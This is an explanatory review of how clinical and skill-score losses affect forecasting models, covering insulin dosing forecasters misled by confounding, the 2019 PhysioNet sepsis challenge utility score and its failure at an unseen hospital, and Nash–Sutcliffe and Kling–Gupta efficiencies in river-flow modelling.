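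For changes in basal insulin, six models predicted the wrong direction in more than 90 percent of cases. Five were neural networks, but the sixth was ARIMAX, a linear model with only 98 coefficients, so small models can make this error too. DLinear doesn't use the insulin inputs, so it always predicts that a change in insulin has no effect. Even so, its typical error in the size of the effect was 52 mg/dL, about half that of PatchMLP, which learned about insulin from the records.

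Predictions for boluses were better, with ARIMAX getting the direction right in 86 percent of cases and PatchMLP in 76 percent.

The researchers also had each model choose a plan. For every candidate, they calculated the average Blood Glucose Risk Index over the forecast, an index that rises as glucose becomes too low or too high. The model's choice was the plan with the lowest forecast risk. Its regret is the extra risk in the simulator compared with the best plan on the menu. These are the results for PatchMLP with the two losses, where the regrets are point estimates:

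| Insulin changed | Loss | Correct direction (%) | Error in predicted effect (mg/dL) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal | Usual | 5.9 (2.5–10.3) | 100.3 (93.1–107.6) | 4.72 |
| Basal | GLIMMER's | 5.6 (2.5–9.7) | 99.8 (93.2–106.7) | 4.75 |
| Bolus | Usual | 76.4 (71.7–81.0) | 31.1 (27.9–34.4) | 1.88 |
| Bolus | GLIMMER's | 73.4 (68.9–77.9) | 31.4 (28.6–34.5) | 1.72 |

The clinical loss made almost no difference to direction or effect size. Its lower regret for boluses is weak evidence of better dosing, because the two versions chose the best plan in 30 and 31.25 percent of episodes. That gap is probably a single episode, since all the published rates are multiples of 1.25 percent, which suggests there were 80 episodes.

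Keeping Control-IQ's own basal plan gave a regret of 3.04, lower than every trained model's, so using the models to change basal insulin made simulated glucose worse. For boluses, PatchMLP improved on Control-IQ's regret of 3.90. But always choosing one option from the menu would have given a regret of only 1.15, although the researchers picked that option after seeing the test results.

Namazi and Shakeri warn against treating these numbers as dosing advice. The simulation counts risk for only four hours, so it may favour large doses that would cause low glucose later. When they removed the largest doses from the available options, the models still chose badly. The networks' basal regrets were about 3.0 to 3.2, compared with 0.2 for the best fixed option.

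### Why the models learn that insulin raises glucose

Controllers give more insulin when glucose is high or rising. In the ordinary simulated records, higher insulin delivery is therefore correlated with *higher* glucose afterwards, at about 0.45 for both basal and bolus insulin. This is confounding, where something that affects the choice of treatment also affects the outcome. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin themselves, the correlation was −0.93 for basal and −0.90 for boluses.

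Giving the models future insulin as an input makes the problem worse. During training, that input is the insulin Control-IQ delivered over the next four hours, partly in response to glucose during those hours. A high basal rate two hours ahead is therefore a clue that glucose was high around then. Using this clue improves forecasts on ordinary records, but the clue is unreliable when someone changes the dose for another reason.

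An example shows why weighting the errors doesn't help. Suppose a meal that the model can't see follows a given history half the time. The controller gives 3 units of insulin if there is a meal and 1 if there isn't. Each extra unit lowers glucose by 15 mg/dL.

| Situation | Controller's dose | Glucose with 1 unit | Glucose with 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 3 units | 230 | 200 |
| No meal | 1 unit | 120 | 90 |
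| True average of both situations | | 175 | 145 |
| What the records show | | 120 | 200 |

Giving 3 units of insulin instead of 1 lowers glucose by 30 on average. But the records contain only the outcomes of doses the controller chose, which are 200 after 3 units and 120 after 1. A network trained on these records learns that the two extra units raise glucose by 80. A dosing program that used the network to aim for 120 would choose 1 unit, and glucose would reach 230 when there was a meal.

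With range weights on squared error, the network learns a weighted mean of the outcomes recorded for each history and dose. In the example, each dose has only one recorded outcome, so the forecasts remain 120 and 200 however heavily errors on highs are weighted. If there were several possible outcomes, the weights would change the forecasts, but the forecasts would still summarise what followed the recorded doses. The weights can't add information about what would have happened with a different dose.

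The probability-first approach doesn't solve this either. Even if a forecaster such as SoTra learned the exact probabilities of the outcomes in the records, a dosing program that weighted them by clinical harm would still compare the wrong outcomes. Those probabilities are enough for an alarm, which only has to predict what will happen under the usual treatment.

Confounding also helps explain why the models did worse on basal insulin than on boluses. In the records, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with a 65.5 mg/dL rise in glucose, but in the controlled runs it lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For boluses, the records showed a rise of 7.5 and the controlled runs a fall of 3.3, so the misleading association was smaller relative to the real effect. Namazi and Shakeri say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish confounding as the only cause.

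### An accurate forecaster that controlled glucose badly

A model can also learn the wrong effect of insulin when people dose by a simple rule. In *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024) simulated ten adults who calculated their mealtime boluses from the carbohydrates they were about to eat, with some error in the estimates and timing. Insulin and carbohydrates therefore rose and fell together in the training data.

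Suppose each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 35 mg/dL, and everyone takes exactly one unit per 10 grams. A 60-gram meal then raises glucose by 240 mg/dL and the 6 units of insulin lower it by 210, for a net rise of 30. A model in which carbohydrates do nothing and each unit of insulin *raises* glucose by 5 mg/dL would also predict 30, and would match the correct model for every other meal size. Any loss that only compares forecasts with recorded outcomes gives both models the same value, however it weights the errors. Real dosing is less regular, so real data contain a little information about the separate effects of carbohydrate and insulin.

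Lee and colleagues trained an LSTM on 70 days of data from each virtual adult and compared it with the forecaster in Loop, an open-source insulin delivery system whose formulas represent insulin and carbohydrates separately. They connected each forecaster to the same dosing program. At every meal, the program generated 50 random bolus sizes, used the forecaster to predict glucose over the next four hours for each, and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk.

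| Measure | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 30 minutes, ordinary test data (mg/dL) | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, doses considered by the program (mg/dL) | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL (%) | 77.1 | 86.2 |
| Time below 70 (%) | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Time above 180 (%) | 17.4 | 10.1 |

The LSTM was much more accurate than Loop on ordinary test data, but it left glucose both below and above range for more of the day. Its four-hour RMSE was 22.7 mg/dL for combinations of insulin and carbohydrates like those in its training data and 62.8 for other combinations. Loop's error was about 50 for both. When Lee and colleagues entered a bolus without a meal, the LSTM tended to forecast that glucose would rise.

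This is a clear case of a better score leading to worse treatment, but only in a simulation of ten virtual adults with one dosing program. Lee and colleagues expect neural networks that learn the separate effects correctly to do better eventually, and they don't conclude that hand-written formulas are better in general. They also suggest that data from automated pumps might be less of a problem, because those pumps' insulin doses don't follow carbohydrates so closely. Namazi and Shakeri's results with Control-IQ show that such data can still mislead a network, because the pump responds to glucose.

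### Losses that penalise the wrong direction

A loss can help with this problem if it adds knowledge about insulin that isn't in the records. A simple way is to run the network twice on the same history, once with extra insulin, and add a penalty if the second forecast is higher:

(ŷ(x, a) − y)² + λ × max(0, ŷ(x, a + 1) − ŷ(x, a))

Here x is the history, a is the dose, a + 1 is that dose plus one unit, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss can be computed one training example at a time, so it suits mini-batches. However, the penalty doesn't ensure that the predicted effect of insulin is the right size. In the example with the unseen meal, a strong penalty would lead a flexible network to forecast about 160 mg/dL for either dose. The network would no longer predict that insulin raises glucose, but it would predict no effect instead of a fall of 30 mg/dL.

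In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) tested a directional penalty on real data from 13 people in Manchester and the 12 in OhioT1DM. They trained a separate LSTM for each person, with a loss that favoured forecasts that fell with insulin and rose with carbohydrates. When they increased the insulin input in steps, the forecast fell in networks trained with the penalty but rose in otherwise identical networks trained without it. The difference was statistically significant in both groups.

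A plain LSTM without these additions had the lowest error one step ahead, so a developer choosing by RMSE would have rejected the penalty. At one and two hours, persistence had a lower RMSE than every network Ibrahim and colleagues trained, although it can't respond to insulin. The networks made these longer forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in, so the result may not apply to networks that predict an hour ahead directly.

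The directional test also measures nearly the same thing the penalty rewards. A network that passes has learned the sign it was trained to produce, but its dose estimates could still be far off. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore describe the test as a preliminary screen, not a validation of safety.

Other researchers build in more detailed knowledge. *Hybrid2 Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) combines a physiological model with a neural network. It adds a loss term based on the ranking of several treatments' effects, which experts may know even when they don't know the exact sizes. *Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables* (Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens, 2023) changes the network itself, separating the effect of occasional inputs such as meals from the rest of the forecast and using medical knowledge to restrict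 that effect. The same three researchers address forecasters intended for dosing in *Learning control-ready forecasters for blood glucose management* (2024), one of the papers that Namazi and Shakeri cite as a reason for testing changed actions.

Training on data in which the dose varies independently of glucose would address the cause more directly. In the example, a controller that chose between 1 and 3 units at random would produce records averaging 175 for 1 unit and 145 for 3 units, and a model trained with ordinary squared error would then learn the correct effect of the dose. Random dosing would be dangerous for patients but is easy in a simulator. Namazi and Shakeri used their changed insulin plans only for testing, so their study doesn't show how much training on such data would help.

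### Evidence that predictions can improve control

Herrero and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about forecasts in *Glucose Predictions Improve Glycemic Control*. They tested the prediction features of a CGM app made by the company Roche on 204 "digital twins", simulated patients fitted to records from the REPLACE-BG trial. The app warns of a low within 30 minutes, forecasts glucose for two hours, and estimates the risk of a low overnight. Roche's *Glucose predictions can improve glycemic control* (2026) gives the results for different amounts of fast-acting carbohydrate eaten after each low-glucose warning:

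| Simulated treatment | Time below 70 mg/dL (%) | Average glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CGM | 4.0 | 151.6 |
| Predictions, 5 g | 2.1 | 149.1 |
| Predictions, 10 g | 1.1 | 153.4 |
| Predictions, 15 g | 0.8 | 159.6 |

With 10 grams, time between 70 and 180 mg/dL also rose by 3.6 percentage points, and daily alarms for low glucose fell by 67 percent. Going from 10 to 15 grams prevented few further lows and raised average glucose by 6 mg/dL.

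An earlier simulation of 20 twins, *Evaluating Glycemic Benefits of an AI-driven Glucose Prediction App*, tested the features separately. The low-glucose warning, followed by 15 grams of carbohydrate, cut time below 70 mg/dL from 4.2 to 0.5 percent. The two-hour forecast, which prompted earlier or additional insulin when it exceeded 220 mg/dL, cut time above 180 mg/dL from 25.3 to 22.0 percent but slightly increased time below 70 mg/dL.

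These findings are compatible with the dosing failures. Someone who gets a low-glucose warning can eat sugar, which raises glucose whether or not the forecaster has learned the effect of insulin, so the forecast only has to be right about the approaching low. Even the extra insulin in the smaller study depended on a forecast crossing a fixed threshold, not on the app comparing the predicted effects of different doses.

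The size of the benefit depends on how people respond. Herrero and colleagues modelled that response with probabilities, and real users may ignore warnings or eat too much. The simulations compared having predictions with not having them, so they don't show whether a forecaster trained on a clinical loss would help more than an ordinary one.

A study of 249 adults over 8,158 nights provides some evidence from real use. The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* (2026) reports that the odds of a low were 20 percent smaller on nights when people had used the app's bedtime prediction. But users chose when to check it and may also have been more careful about food and insulin on those nights, so the study can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the extra care. Herrero and colleagues call for a clinical trial to confirm the simulated benefit.

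## Sepsis alerts trained on a clinical utility score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages tissue or causes organs to fail. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so an alarm that gave a few hours' warning could save lives. As with low glucose, a missed warning and a false alarm cause very different amounts of harm.

In 2019 the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a yearly open competition on medical data, asked teams to predict sepsis in intensive-care patients. The organisers ranked entries with a utility function that added or deducted points for each alert according to its timing. Several teams also used that function in training. The organisers then tested every entry on patients from a hospital system whose data no team had seen.

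### How the score works

In *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019) gave the teams hourly records for 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, A and B, with up to 40 variables, including vital signs, blood tests and age. For each hour, each entry had to output either an alert or no alert, using only the data available by then. The points depend on the time of sepsis onset and change linearly between the hours in the table.

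| Hour | Alert | No alert | Gain from alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 12 hours before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours before | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Any hour, patient never develops sepsis | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The organisers add up the points over all hours and patients, then normalise the total:

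(total − total with no alerts) / (best possible total − total with no alerts)

A perfect entry scores 1, and one that never alerts scores 0. A negative score means the alerts did more harm than good, by the organisers' values.

Suppose a patient's record starts at hour 1 and sepsis begins at hour 48. These are the scores for different patterns of alerts, normalised for this patient alone:

| When the model alerts | Points | Normalised score |
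|---|---|---|
| Never | −10.0 | 0 |
| At hour 42 only | −9.0 | 0.06 |
| From hour 48 onwards | −2.7 | 0.42 |
| From hour 42 onwards | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| From hour 36 onwards | 7.5 | 1 |
| From hour 1 onwards | 5.75 | 0.90 |

A single alert at the ideal time, six hours before onset, scores almost nothing, because the model loses points for every later hour without a repeat alert. A doctor might need only that one alert. An alarm that sounds from admission onwards scores 0.90, although it doesn't indicate when sepsis will begin.

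Alerting all the time would lose points overall across a whole hospital, because there were about 13 patients without sepsis for each one with it. At an average of about 38 hours per patient, constant alerts would lose about 24 points on those 13 patients and gain about 16 on the one with sepsis.

### Why a model can train on it

If a model outputs a probability p of alerting, its expected points for an hour are

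p × (points for an alert) + (1 − p) × (points for no alert)

This equals the points for no alert plus p times the gain from alerting. It is linear in p, so it has a usable slope even though each alert is a yes-or-no decision. The points also add up over hours, and the normalisation constants don't depend on the model, so the score suits mini-batch training, although the gradient is still noisy because sepsis is rare.

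The straight line has a drawback for neural networks. A network usually produces p with an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1, so the slope that reaches its weights is the gain times p(1 − p). If the network gives p = 0.01 at the onset of sepsis, this slope is about 0.017, while cross-entropy weighted by the same gain has a slope of 1.65, a hundred times larger. Training directly on expected utility would therefore barely correct the network's most confident misses.

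The output p also can't be read as the probability of sepsis. Suppose a patient with a given history develops sepsis six hours later with probability q and otherwise never develops it. The expected gain from alerting is q − 0.05 × (1 − q), which is positive when q is above 4.8 percent. The best p is therefore 1 whether q is 5 percent or 95 percent.

### How the leading teams used it

The best-documented leading entries used gradient-boosted decision trees instead of neural networks. This method builds many small trees in sequence, each reducing the loss left by the trees before it. Like neural network training, it follows the slope of a loss, so the teams faced much the same choice of objective.

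*Utilisation of the Signature Method to Identify the Early Onset of Sepsis* describes the winning entry, by Morrill, Kormilitzin and colleagues, who trained trees to predict the gain from alerting, with squared error as the loss. Training on squared error leads to a forecast of the mean. That suits this decision, because the best rule is to alert whenever the expected gain is above zero, but in glucose forecasting the mean can hide a possible low.

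The "signatures" in the title are mathematical summaries of how measurements change over time and in what order. Adding them raised the score on held-out training data from 0.422 to 0.434. A model that used only the time since admission scored 0.282, almost two thirds of the winning score, without any information about the patient's condition. Morrill and colleagues say that training on the utility improved their score significantly, but their comparison of inputs doesn't isolate that effect.

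Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, proved that maximising the utility is the same as minimising a weighted count of wrong decisions. The correct decision for each hour is to alert if doing so would raise the utility, and the weight is how much alerting would change it. Training needs a gradient, which a count doesn't provide, so they replaced the count with cross-entropy using the same weights. They then tried every possible alarm threshold on the training data and kept the one with the highest utility. Their entry came sixth, with a score of 0.332.

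*Automated Prediction of Sepsis Onset Using Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Du, Sadr and de Chazal, 2019) used cruder weights. It gave every hour with a positive label 40 times the weight of other hours, the ratio of the largest penalty for a miss (2) to the penalty for a false alarm (0.05). This ignores timing, although the gain from alerting doubles between six hours before onset and three hours after it. The entry came second, with a score of 0.345. The two entries differed in other ways too, but more exact weights were not enough to win.

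Neural networks did well in a follow-up hackathon. *A Multi-Task Imputation and Classification Neural Architecture for Early Prediction of Sepsis* (Chang, Rubin and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that fills in missing measurements and predicts sepsis. According to Du and colleagues, the network came second, and its loss approximated the utility with weights that changed over time.

### What happened at the third hospital

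The final test used 24,819 hidden patients from hospital systems A, B and C. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, list the scores of the five best official entries:

| Rank | All hidden patients | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3 | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
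| 4 | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5 | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |

At hospital C, all five did worse than a model that never alerts, but they may have kept most of their ability to recognise sepsis. A common measure of that ability is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Du and colleagues' entry had an AUROC of 0.805 at hospital C, close to its 0.811 at A and 0.853 at B, while its utility fell from about 0.4 to −0.04.

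AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, whereas utility also depends on the alarm threshold. A threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another simply because sepsis is less common there. Suppose an entry earns 60 percent of the points available on patients with sepsis and raises alerts in 20 percent of the hours of patients without it. If 7.3 percent of patients develop sepsis, as in the training data, the entry scores about 0.32. If only 3 percent do, it scores about −0.10, because there are more false alarms for each patient with sepsis.

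Du and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The F measure, which combines the share of positive hours caught with the share of alerts that were correct, fell from at least 0.13 at A and B to 0.05 at C. But differences in measurement habits could also have pushed the predicted risks above the threshold. Morrill and colleagues point out that their inputs depended on doctors' decisions and local policies. They had counted how often staff measured each laboratory value, reasoning that worried doctors order more tests.

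*Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) attributes the results to overfitting, and suggests weak regularisation, noisy data or differences between the hospitals as reasons. Differences between the hospitals seem the most likely, because the winning entry scored about as well on hidden patients from hospitals A and B as on held-out training patients, so it hadn't simply memorised its examples.

The entries therefore failed at hospital C mainly because the models and their thresholds did not transfer. The problem was visible in the utility score, and a developer with some data from hospital C could have reset the threshold before using the alarm. Reyna and Clifford found that combining the votes of 70 entries also helped, especially at hospital C, although many entries made the same errors there.

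### The case for utility over AUROC

This result supports the organisers' main argument for their score. In their results paper, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) argue that AUROC does not reward early detection or directly penalise false alarms. It also has no alarm threshold, though a hospital has to choose one. Their score accounts for all three, and hospitals can change its values to suit their priorities.

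AUROC and utility ranked the entries fairly similarly at hospitals A and B, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84, but at C the correlation was only 0.05. An entry's AUROC at A or B predicted its AUROC at C well, with correlations of about 0.94, but its utility at A or B did not predict its utility at C. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have had little warning that the alarms would perform so badly at C.

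Reyna and colleagues conclude that traditional measures don't necessarily capture clinical utility. The disagreement with AUROC can't establish that by itself, because the inference depends on the organisers' points measuring clinical utility correctly. The organisers chose the points to reflect "broad clinical realities" and didn't test whether higher scores led to better patient outcomes.

### Alarms that sound a day early

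Two teams that trained on the utility found that their alarms came much earlier than the organisers intended. The median first alarm came 27 hours before onset for Hammoud and colleagues and 25 hours before onset for Morrill and colleagues, although the score does not reward alerts more than 12 hours ahead. In Hammoud and colleagues' tests, the threshold with the highest utility also led to at least one alarm for 45 percent of patients who never developed sepsis.

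Hammoud and colleagues blame the score's weights. The score penalises a wrong decision at onset 33 times as heavily as one made more than 12 hours earlier, so the model can score better by giving many early false alerts if that improves its chance of alerting at onset. For the example patient, an alarm that started 27 hours early and stayed on would lose only 0.75 of a possible 17.5 points.

The score is probably not the only cause. Morrill and colleagues cite two other studies whose sepsis models had median warning times of 28 and 48 hours. They suggest that their own model may be detecting chronic conditions that make sepsis likely, which would be useful to know but would not predict when sepsis will start.

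*SepsisLens* (2026), a more recent warning system, computes its main loss using only the hours before onset and gives extra weight to positive hours to encourage earlier detection. In the challenge, by contrast, the gain from alerting keeps growing until three hours after onset. SepsisLens also uses focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that reduces the influence of hours the model already predicts well.

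Giving sepsis cases extra weight in training can raise the number of false alarms. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) tried a weighted log loss, found more false alarms and returned to the unweighted loss. That was reasonable, but changing the alarm threshold might have had the same effect.

### Labels that record clinicians' suspicion

The challenge rewards alerts according to their timing relative to the recorded onset of sepsis, which depends partly on what clinicians did. The organisers defined onset as the earlier of two events: suspicion of infection, dated from the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, and a two-point worsening in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The worsening had to come no more than 24 hours before the suspicion or 12 hours after it.

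Suppose a doctor is worried about a patient and orders a lactate test, often used to check for sepsis, at 10:00. She orders cultures and antibiotics at 14:00, and the patient's organs begin to fail at 18:00. The recorded onset of sepsis is 14:00. If a model reacts to the lactate test and alerts from 11:00 onwards, the doctor would learn nothing new from the alert, but the model would earn a normalised score of 0.67 on this patient, provided the patient had already been in intensive care for at least half a day.

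Conversely, a correct alert loses points if no clinician suspected sepsis, because a patient without cultures and a sustained course of antibiotics counts as not having it. Training on the score therefore rewards agreement with clinicians and makes the model less likely to detect the cases they missed, where an alert could be most valuable.

Clinicians' decisions help to define the sepsis outcome itself, so even a model that predicts the labels perfectly may add little. This problem differs from the confounding in the insulin models, where clinicians' or controllers' decisions distorted the apparent effect of treatment.

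The challenge gives its highest reward to alerts six hours before sepsis onset, which may also be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before onset under Sepsis-3, the definition on which the challenge based its labels. That is an hour before the alert with the highest reward. However, all eight cases were sepsis, and doctors on a busy ward may be slower to suspect it.

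### Testing alerts before treatment begins

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much these labels can inflate the apparent value of an alarm. The study tested a widely used commercial sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. The model, which wasn't part of the challenge, is a form of logistic regression that updates a patient's risk every 20 minutes.

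Kamran and colleagues first counted all predictions up to discharge, then only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only those made before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The signs were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged (%) | Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
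| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79 | 16 |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38 | 8 |
| Before signs of treatment | 0.47 | 20 | 5 |

The Epic model was no better than guessing before clinicians acted. Their orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8 percent of cases, so an evaluation that stops at onset still includes many predictions made after someone had recognised the problem. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which let it respond directly to treatment.

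Part of the decline probably comes from having less information earlier in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, but by less, from 0.60 to 0.51. The result also depends on which signs set the cutoff. When they counted predictions up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, ignoring diagnostic tests, the Epic model's AUROC was 0.55.

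The study used AUROC, which the challenge organisers had criticised, but by changing which hours counted, it revealed a failure that their utility score could miss. Crediting only alerts that come before the first sign of treatment could correct a utility score in the same way, though patients whose sepsis nobody recognised would still have the wrong label.

Even correct alerts can lose their value if there are too many false ones. In the strictest test, 19 of every 20 patients the Epic model flagged didn't develop sepsis during their stay. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alerts could lead staff to ignore alerts (alarm fatigue) and to give unnecessary antibiotics. They cite earlier work suggesting that about 60 percent of alerts should be correct. The challenge's scoring implies a far more permissive standard, because alerting six hours before onset scores better on average than not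 alerting, even when the chance of sepsis is only 5 percent.

Evidence from hospitals that use the Epic model is also discouraging. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis didn't receive antibiotics any sooner when the model was in use. Time to antibiotics is a more direct test of an alarm than AUROC or utility, because earlier treatment is the main way a sepsis alert could help.

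## River-flow and weather models trained on their own skill scores

Sepsis labels depend on what clinicians suspected, so a poor result can reflect the labels as much as the model. River and weather forecasters have far better records, because gauges and weather stations have measured outcomes for decades and forecasting a storm doesn't affect whether it arrives. Researchers in both fields have trained networks on the squared-error scores they use for ranking. The resulting forecasts vary too little and understate floods and storms, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

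### Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency as a score and a loss

Hydrologists commonly grade river-flow models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the observed flow)

The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is a score that dates from 1970. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average flow scores 0. *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology* (Melsen, Puy and colleagues, 2025) examines the social factors behind the score's adoption and links its spread to advances in computing.

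For a single river the variance is a constant, so minimising MSE also maximises NSE. Across many rivers the two differ, because large, wet rivers have the largest errors and dominate the MSE. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, faced this problem when they trained one LSTM on 531 river basins in the United States. The network received 270 days of weather and 27 fixed characteristics of each basin, such as its elevation and soil, and predicted the flow on the last day. For each example, their loss was

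(ŷ − y)² / (s + 0.1)²

where s is the standard deviation of that river's flow over the training period. The 0.1 stops the loss from exploding for rivers that hardly vary. If one river has a standard deviation of 5 and another 0.5, an error of 1 counts about 72 times as much on the steadier river.

This works in mini-batches because Kratzert and colleagues computed s once, before training, which avoids the bias in GLIMMER's batch-by-batch averages. If they had computed the variance inside each batch, a river with only one day in the batch would have had a variance of zero.

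The table gives averages over eight training runs.

| Inputs | Loss | Mean NSE | Median NSE | Rivers with NSE of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | MSE | 0.24 | 0.60 | 44 |
| Weather only | NSE | 0.39 | 0.59 | 28 |
| Weather and basin characteristics | MSE | 0.66 | 0.73 | 6 |
| Weather and basin characteristics | NSE | 0.69 | 0.73 | 2 |

The new loss improved forecasts for some of the worst-predicted rivers and left those for the typical river unchanged, as the weighting should. Averaging the forecasts of eight MSE-trained networks that used basin characteristics also improved the worst forecasts, giving a mean NSE of 0.71 and leaving three rivers at or below zero.

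### Why the best NSE understates floods

Dividing by the variance makes rivers comparable, but the loss for each river is still squared error. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, worked out what that rewards. Let μ stand for the average flow and σ for its standard deviation, with subscripts for predicted and observed values. Then

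MSE = σ_pred² + σ_obs² − 2r × σ_pred × σ_obs + (μ_pred − μ_obs)²

where r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow. Dividing by σ_obs² and subtracting the result from 1 gives

NSE = 2ar − a² − b²

Here a is the ratio of predicted to observed variability, σ_pred/σ_obs, and b is the error in the average flow divided by σ_obs. An ideal model has r = 1, a = 1 and b = 0. For a fixed correlation r, the slope of NSE with respect to a is 2r − 2a, so NSE is highest at a = r. Since no real model has a perfect correlation, the score is always highest when the predicted flows vary less than the real river's.

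Suppose a river's flow has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and sometimes reaches 60. The last column of the table shows the average prediction for those flood days from models with no overall bias, assuming predicted flow rises linearly with observed flow.

| Correlation r | Variability ratio a | NSE | Average prediction for a flood of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 42 |
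| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 50.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 60 |

When the correlation r is 0.8, the model with 80 percent of the true variability (a = 0.8) scores highest, although it predicts the flood as 42. The model with r = 0.81 and a = 1 scores lower, even though its correlation is better and its variability is exactly right.

Gupta and colleagues found real cases of this. On the Zaya River in Austria, one set of model parameters had a correlation of 0.714, a variability ratio of 0.87 and an average flow 1.9 percent too high. Another set improved all three, to 0.733, 1.03 and 0.1 percent, but lowered the NSE from 0.484 to 0.452.

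The results from Kratzert and colleagues' network closely match the algebra. When the variability ratio a equals the correlation r and the bias b is zero, NSE equals r², so a should be about the square root of the NSE. On the 447 rivers they used for comparison with other models, the NSE-trained LSTM had a median NSE of 0.731, whose square root is 0.855. Its median variability ratio was 0.85, and it underestimated the highest 2 percent of flows by 14.8 percent.

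Averaging eight of these networks raised the median NSE to 0.758 but slightly increased the understatement of the highest flows, to 15.7 percent, plausibly because averaging flattens peaks when the networks' predictions differ in timing or size. Still, every conventional hydrological model in the comparison understated the highest flows by at least 18.5 percent. The network kept more of the real variability because its predictions correlated better with the observed flows.

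Setting a equal to r is defensible. In the example, the observed flow averages 42 when the best-scoring model predicts 42, so the prediction is an unbiased mean, as squared error requires. Gupta and colleagues consider this sensible for forecasts in normal conditions, but object when the question is "If a flood occurs, can we forecast (simulate) it?" On actual flood days, the same model's predictions are, on average, far too low. A warning service could compensate by lowering its alarm threshold, as with the glucose forecast of 92, but an engineer who used the uncorrected peaks to design a flood wall would build it too low.

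### The Kling–Gupta efficiency and its critics

Gupta and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which has a separate target for each component:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

β is the average predicted flow divided by the average observed flow. With r at 0.8 and the correct average flow, KGE is 0.72 when a is 0.8 and 0.80 when a is 1, so it no longer favours damped flows.

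They tested it on 49 Austrian basins by fitting a simple rainfall model with six adjustable parameters to five years of data, with each score in turn. The variability ratio came within 10 percent of its ideal value in only 18 percent of basins under NSE but in all of them under KGE, which gave almost the same correlations and only slightly lower NSE. Over three later years, the median variability ratio of the KGE-fitted models was still about right, although results varied more between basins. KGE doesn't remove the problem with floods, because a model with r = 0.8 and a = 1 still predicts 50 for a flood of 60.

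KGE is also awkward for mini-batch training. Correlation and variability are properties of a whole series, but a random batch may hold only one day from a given river. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem because their search algorithm needed no gradient and ran the model over the full calibration period about 2,000 times per fit.

A more serious criticism is that errors can cancel. In *When best is the enemy of good*, Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023) compared two artificial models of a river with two floods. Both predicted the first flood at 75 percent of its true size. One predicted the second flood perfectly, while the other overestimated it by 20 percent.

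| Prediction for the second flood | r | a | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 20 percent too large | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

These components give a KGE of about 0.84 for the model that gets one flood right and 0.95 for the model that gets both wrong. Overestimating the second flood makes up for the water missing from the first and restores the overall variability. NSE ranks the two correctly, at about 0.96 and 0.92, because squared errors can't cancel.

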